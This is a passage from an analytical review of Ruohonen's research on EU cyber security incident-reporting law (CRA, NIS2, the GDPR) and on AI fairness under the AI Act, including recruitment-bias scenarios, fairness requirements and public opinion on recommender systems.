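A patch for the firewall was already available, but the companies hadn't installed it. Ruohonen and his co-authors write that the CRA's requirement for security updates, preferably automatic ones, would have prevented the attacks. This claim is too confident, because the act requires automatic updates only "where applicable" and lets users postpone them or opt out, as Ruohonen explains in his comparison of the act with the GDPR. An energy company may also have good reasons not to let a critical system update automatically.

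Their interpretation of near misses as false positives is also doubtful. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented. A false positive is an alarm with no real attack behind it, whereas a blocked attack is real, and a record of it could be useful to other companies.

They find that many bodies are involved in crisis management, with no clear account of who does what. NIS2 set up EU-CyCLONe, a network of national authorities for large-scale incidents, alongside the existing network of CSIRTs. The country holding the presidency of the Council, where national governments meet, activates the EU's political response after consulting the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. The plans mention many organisations, from ENISA to Europol, that could contribute to the technical analysis behind that decision, but do not make clear how they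 would carry it out. The authors fear delays, but they knew of no cyber security crisis on this scale in Europe, so nobody could say how well the system would work.

They also expect strict deadlines and penalties to make some organisations report "eagerly and possibly incautiously", the opposite of the underreporting that Ruohonen and Timmers fear. Both could happen, since a cautious company may report every suspicion while another waits for evidence it can't dispute.

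### Overlapping duties and the EU's simplification

Besides the manufacturer's reports, the router attack could lead to reports from customers under other laws. An electricity company that bought the routers would have to report a significant incident under NIS2 if the attack severely disrupted its service. If the attackers also took personal data, the company would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR, unless the breach was unlikely to put the people concerned at risk.

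Ruohonen criticises the laws for not connecting these duties. The CRA and NIS2 have nearly the same deadlines, but they define incidents differently and apply to different companies. He and his co-authors assume that after a manufacturer reports a severe incident, the CSIRT or ENISA should warn the organisations that use the product, but say it remains to be seen how this will work.

Ruohonen had raised a broader version of this problem in his 2024 paper on incoherence. The paper covers the CRA, NIS2, a directive on the resilience of critical infrastructure (CER) and the Cyber Solidarity Act, which provides for joint detection of attacks and a reserve of experts. He distinguishes horizontal incoherence, such as member states applying the same directive differently, from vertical incoherence between member states and the EU. One example of horizontal incoherence is that the CER directive provides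 for background checks on staff in sensitive jobs, but the EU has no common standard for such checks.

Ruohonen's most original concern is about trust. ENISA receives details of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and he worries that these could reach other EU bodies that have a reason to develop their own exploits, such as Europol's cyber crime centre. He found no clear barriers between the agencies in the four policies. He gives no example of details being passed on in this way, and he describes the paper as a reflection on possible problems rather than an evaluation. Two of the four laws were still proposals when he wrote it. He thinks the policies will probably improve security substantially despite these problems.

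*Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, August 2025) compares how five laws treat risk: the GDPR, the CRA, NIS2, the CER directive and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which governs security certificates for products. All five combine the probability of an event with its impact. Only the CER directive covers natural disasters. Ruohonen and his co-authors suggest that a company subject to several of these laws could do one risk analysis for the overlapping requirements and deal with the rest case by case.

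They also find that none of the five laws recognises acceptable or residual risk. That finding depends on how one reads the qualifying words in the laws. The GDPR, for example, lets organisations take the cost of security measures into account, which seems to accept that some risk will remain. They say that such words relax the requirements, and that authorities and courts will have to settle their meaning. They left case law out of their analysis.

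The EU has since begun to simplify some of these duties. Under the CRA, a manufacturer can reach all the relevant authorities with one report on ENISA's platform, according to the agency's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Traficom, the Finnish communications agency, announced in *New national act on cyber resilience enters into force on 1 June* (2026) that the Commission is also repealing separate cyber security rules for radio equipment from 11 December 2027 to avoid duplicating the CRA. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang had noted that overlap in their comparison with the GDPR. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would create a single entry point for incident reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR.

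These measures address part of Ruohonen's criticism. With a shared entry point, the electricity company would not have to file the same facts twice, but its staff would still have to work out which legal definitions the attack met. Companies can adopt his suggestion of a single risk analysis without new legislation, though it doesn't reduce the number of reports they must file.

### Reporting since September 2026

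Early evidence on the CRA's reporting duty mostly concerns the launch. The reporting platform opened on schedule on 11 September 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the act. Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported that it was live in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. ENISA published the list of national teams that receive the reports only on 4 September, a week before the launch, as the same guide noted in *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026).

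At launch, the platform also accepted fewer kinds of reports than Ruohonen and Timmers describe. The CRA allows manufacturers and others to report vulnerabilities and near misses voluntarily, but the platform took only mandatory reports, and the guide lists no date for adding voluntary ones. Reports on the platform therefore can't yet show whether companies would share more than the law requires.

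Testing the prediction of underreporting will take data that the authorities hold. They could, for example, compare the reports with the American catalogue and ask manufacturers about exploited flaws missing from the platform. Testing the prediction of hasty reports will take a count of those the CSIRTs later found to be mistaken. Some of this data may become public, since the CRA requires ENISA to prepare a technical report on product risks every two years, based on the notifications. Judging whether the duties are worth the effort will take companies' own records of staff time and of attacks that a warning helped them stop.

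Published totals may not be enough to estimate how a new law affects the number of incident reports. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national response team, tried to use the EU's existing incident statistics to estimate how many more reports to expect under NIS2. The first eight years appeared to contain only reports under telecommunications rules, with those under the first NIS directive starting in 2020, and the charts did not show what NIS2 had changed.

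## Studies of AI, discrimination law and public opinion

Developers of recruitment software usually need to know the ethnicity of the people in their data to find out whether the software discriminates against an ethnic minority. Under EU law, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but the GDPR generally prohibits them from collecting data on ethnicity and other special categories of personal data. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, asks how developers can check for these biases without breaking the law.

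The list of prohibited grounds also varies. Two EU directives cover ethnic origin, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, among others, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list. Some member states add further grounds, such as trade union membership in Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France. Ruohonen concludes that developers may struggle to apply one standard of fairness across Europe.

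### The method and the six conditions

Ruohonen imagines well-meaning engineers who discover a bias while developing recruitment software and want to correct it by collecting more personal data. By bias he means an unrepresentative sample, such as training data with too few applicants from a minority. He then checks each measure in a plan against the law, and a single invalid measure makes the plan unlawful. He also asks whether a different measure could have achieved the same goal, because the AI Act allows developers to use sensitive data only when nothing else works.

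At the time, that rule was in Article 10(5) of the act. It let developers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
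- no other party receives the data or gets access to it;
- the developer deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first;
- the developer's records explain why the sensitive data was necessary and why other data would not do.

Ruohonen thinks the engineers also need one of the ten exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing such data. He expects the deletion rule to cause trouble because many companies keep retraining their models after launch and would no longer have the data.

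### The recruitment scenarios

Ruohonen works through eight scenarios:

| Scenario | Rule applied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People consent to the use of their data | GDPR: consent must be freely given | Probably unlawful |
| Engineers collect data on age and gender | GDPR: neither is a special category, and a legal obligation may justify the processing | Lawful |
| Engineers collect data on ethnicity | AI Act: six conditions; GDPR: exception for substantial public interest | Lawful if they meet all the conditions |
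| The company reuses the data for marketing | AI Act: strict necessity and deletion; GDPR: purpose limitation | Unlawful |
| Engineers share sensitive data with researchers overseas | AI Act: no access for other parties | Unlawful |
| Engineers collect CVs from personal websites | GDPR: exception for data people have made public, but also lawfulness and transparency | Possibly unlawful |
| Somebody later shows that synthetic or anonymised data would have sufficed | AI Act: no effective alternative | Unlawful |
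| Software discriminates through a proxy, without any sensitive data | GDPR: data minimisation | No clear verdict |

Job applicants can hardly refuse an employer, so their consent can't justify collecting the data. The engineers could still collect the same data under the public interest exception, as in the ethnicity scenario.

The CV scenario depends on an analogy. A photograph on a personal website may reveal someone's ethnicity, and the GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves. Ruohonen still doubts that the plan is lawful, because several authorities fined Clearview AI, a face recognition company, for breaking the GDPR's rules on lawfulness and transparency. Correcting a bias is a more sympathetic purpose than Clearview's, so the fines point to a legal risk but don't settle whether the plan is lawful.

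The scenario about synthetic data is more debatable. Ruohonen suggests that academics could show in a later paper that a company had never needed the sensitive data, which would make collecting it unlawful. But the sixth condition requires the company to record its reasons, which suggests that an authority would look at what the company could reasonably have known at the time. Ruohonen leaves open how the rule will work in practice.

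In the last scenario, the engineers collect no sensitive data, but the software uses a variable that correlates with it. A name can indicate ethnicity, and so can a home address in a segregated city. The engineers could collect every protected characteristic, find the variables that correlate with them, adjust or drop those variables, and then delete the sensitive data. Ruohonen thinks this would conflict with data minimisation and prefers anonymised recruitment, in which applicants leave out details known to lead to discrimination. He cites evidence that anonymised recruitment reduces discrimination, particularly in the early stages of hiring.

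### Comparison with other legal scholarship

EU courts would distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination, which the proxy scenario does not do. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain that direct discrimination, which bases a decision on a protected characteristic, is almost never justifiable. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and an employer can defend the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. An example of indirect discrimination is a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excludes most women.

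Using a proxy counts as direct discrimination when the proxy is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. A home address is probably not linked that closely to ethnicity, so an employer whose software used addresses could try to justify using them. Whether the software in Ruohonen's scenario breaks the law therefore depends on what the employer can prove, which Ruohonen doesn't discuss.

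Ruohonen also criticises fairness researchers for comparing only an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, even though people may face discrimination on several grounds at once. The criticism is fair, but the law has a similar gap. Weerts and colleagues describe a case in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to recognise combined discrimination based on age and sexual orientation because the claimant couldn't prove either separately.

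Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, cites Ruohonen's paper as one of the short studies of fairness under the AI Act. Meding reads Article 10(5) as a legal basis for processing sensitive data, which gives developers a right as well as a burden. Ruohonen treats it as a set of conditions that developers must meet on top of a GDPR exception. The two readings lead to the same result in the ethnicity scenario.

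Meding's other observations limit what can be concluded from Ruohonen's favourable verdicts. The AI Act's main duty to look for bias covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system, but generally not the system's decisions. A developer could therefore meet this duty and still sell software that rejects too many minority applicants, in which case ordinary non-discrimination law would apply. Meding also points out that bias can come from an algorithm's design, whereas Ruohonen's definition covers only unrepresentative data. More data wouldn't necessarily correct a badly designed system, or one that had learned from accurate records of unfair hiring.

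### Changes under the Digital Omnibus on AI

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents, including the six conditions, to a new Article 4a. The new text does not reverse any of Ruohonen's eight verdicts for a company that develops recruitment software, but it affects how secure some of them are and who can rely on them.

Ruohonen's conclusion about the ethnicity scenario, which he called his most important, is now more secure. He had to assume that correcting bias was a substantial public interest, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether authorities and courts would agree. Lawmakers now state in the preamble that correcting bias is such an interest. They also call the provision a legal basis, as Meding did, and write that its conditions ensure compliance with the GDPR's public interest exception. A court could still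 disagree, because a preamble isn't binding.

Article 10(5) applied only to developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use such systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. An employer that suspects the recruitment software it bought is rejecting minority applicants can now collect data on ethnicity to check, if it meets the six conditions. One of these still prohibits access by other parties, so the employer can't send the data to the software's developer.

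The Commission had proposed a wider permission of this kind in 2025. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. Under the final law, the processing must be strictly necessary for everyone who relies on the permission.

For now, the law is more explicit about collecting data on ethnicity to check for bias than about collecting data on age or gender. Article 4a covers only special categories of data, which don't include age and gender. It has been available since the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, so that developers can prepare, but the postponed duty to check recruitment systems for bias starts only in December 2027. Ruohonen suggested a legal obligation as the justification for collecting data on age and gender. Until the duty starts, that argument has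 to rely on the non-discrimination directives, which prohibit discrimination but don't require developers to collect data. A cautious company would probably choose another of the GDPR's grounds, such as its legitimate interests.

### Fairness requirements for software

In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) argue that software often discriminates because nobody wrote down precisely what fairness should mean for it. Their example is a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. A developer can't test this requirement because it doesn't define fair treatment or financial background.

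They write that a usable requirement would name the people to protect, the characteristics the system should not use, any data it may use even if this leads to unequal results, and the measure of fairness. The choice of measure matters because measures can conflict. Individual fairness means that two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics get the same decision. Group fairness means that the system distributes its decisions equally across protected groups. A system can satisfy individual fairness but fail group fairness if, for instance, incomes differ between the groups.

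The authors also warn that protected information can leak from one part of a system to another. A bank may lawfully use a customer's nationality to calculate a money-laundering risk score. If it then feeds that score into the software that sets credit limits, nationality also affects the limit, even though that software never receives the customer's nationality directly.

As a remedy, they propose a knowledge graph, a machine-readable map of how concepts such as protected characteristics, proxies and legal rules relate. One tool would use it to help engineers write requirements, and another would check designs and code against them. In a loan system that sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and the rest to another, the second tool should flag the split if income is a proxy for age. The paper is a plan, and the authors had not yet built or tested the tools.

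They cite Ruohonen's dilemma as one of three challenges and intend to avoid it by testing with synthetic data. This fits the AI Act, which permits the use of sensitive data only when alternatives fail. However, synthetic data can reveal a proxy only if it reproduces the real correlation, such as that between addresses and ethnicity, which someone must measure first. Census statistics, which Ruohonen mentions in his scenario, might provide that measurement for addresses but are less likely to provide it for details such as hobbies on a CV.

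### Public opinion on recommender systems

In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, Ruohonen studies what people think of recommender systems, the software that suggests products, videos or news. Neither this paper nor the two fairness papers deal with AI safety, alignment or the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, so they don't show his views on those subjects.

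His material comes from the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The Commission received 2,863 valid responses between June and September 2020, from citizens, civil society groups, companies and others. Ruohonen analysed the answers to two open questions: whether people could find out why a platform recommended something to them, and what measures recommender systems needed. He used Google Translate for answers in other languages. He sorted the answers into categories, reread them to find themes, and compared these with the final law. He gives the row numbers of the answers behind his observations, so readers can check them in the public dataset.

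Most of the opinions were negative. By his count, 583 respondents found the information insufficient and 58 found it partly or fully sufficient. Many felt that platforms were spying on them, and some suspected that their phones were listening to their conversations. Others complained that the recommendations were bad. People who worked on alcohol policy, for example, kept getting advertisements for alcohol.

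Disinformation, misinformation and hate speech were the most common concern, with 697 mentions. Illegal or harmful content came next with 41, and algorithmic bias and discrimination had 31. Ruohonen noticed identical answers about disinformation in several languages and suspects an organised campaign, though hundreds of the answers were unique.

The respondents most often asked for transparency, followed by a choice over whether to use recommender systems. Others wanted independent audits, better explanations or an outright ban. Companies worried mainly about their trade secrets, and some argued that existing laws dealt with the problem.

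Ruohonen considers the DSA's response weak. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, but he doubts this will educate or empower anyone. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks of their systems. The demand for choice had some effect, since these platforms must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

The study describes the complaints in detail, but it can't support Ruohonen's statement that Europeans have generally negative opinions of recommender systems. People chose to take part in the consultation, and those with a grievance had more reason to take part. Some of the responses came from companies and lobby groups outside Europe. The second question also invited people to name problems by asking which measures were "necessary". Even the finding about poor information is based on only 641 classified answers,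 less than a quarter of all the responses.

Ruohonen is more cautious about whether the systems cause the harms that people described. He notes that researchers disagree about their effect on polarisation and radicalisation. He also sees a tension in the answers, because recommendations as inaccurate as many respondents believed may be less able to manipulate people.
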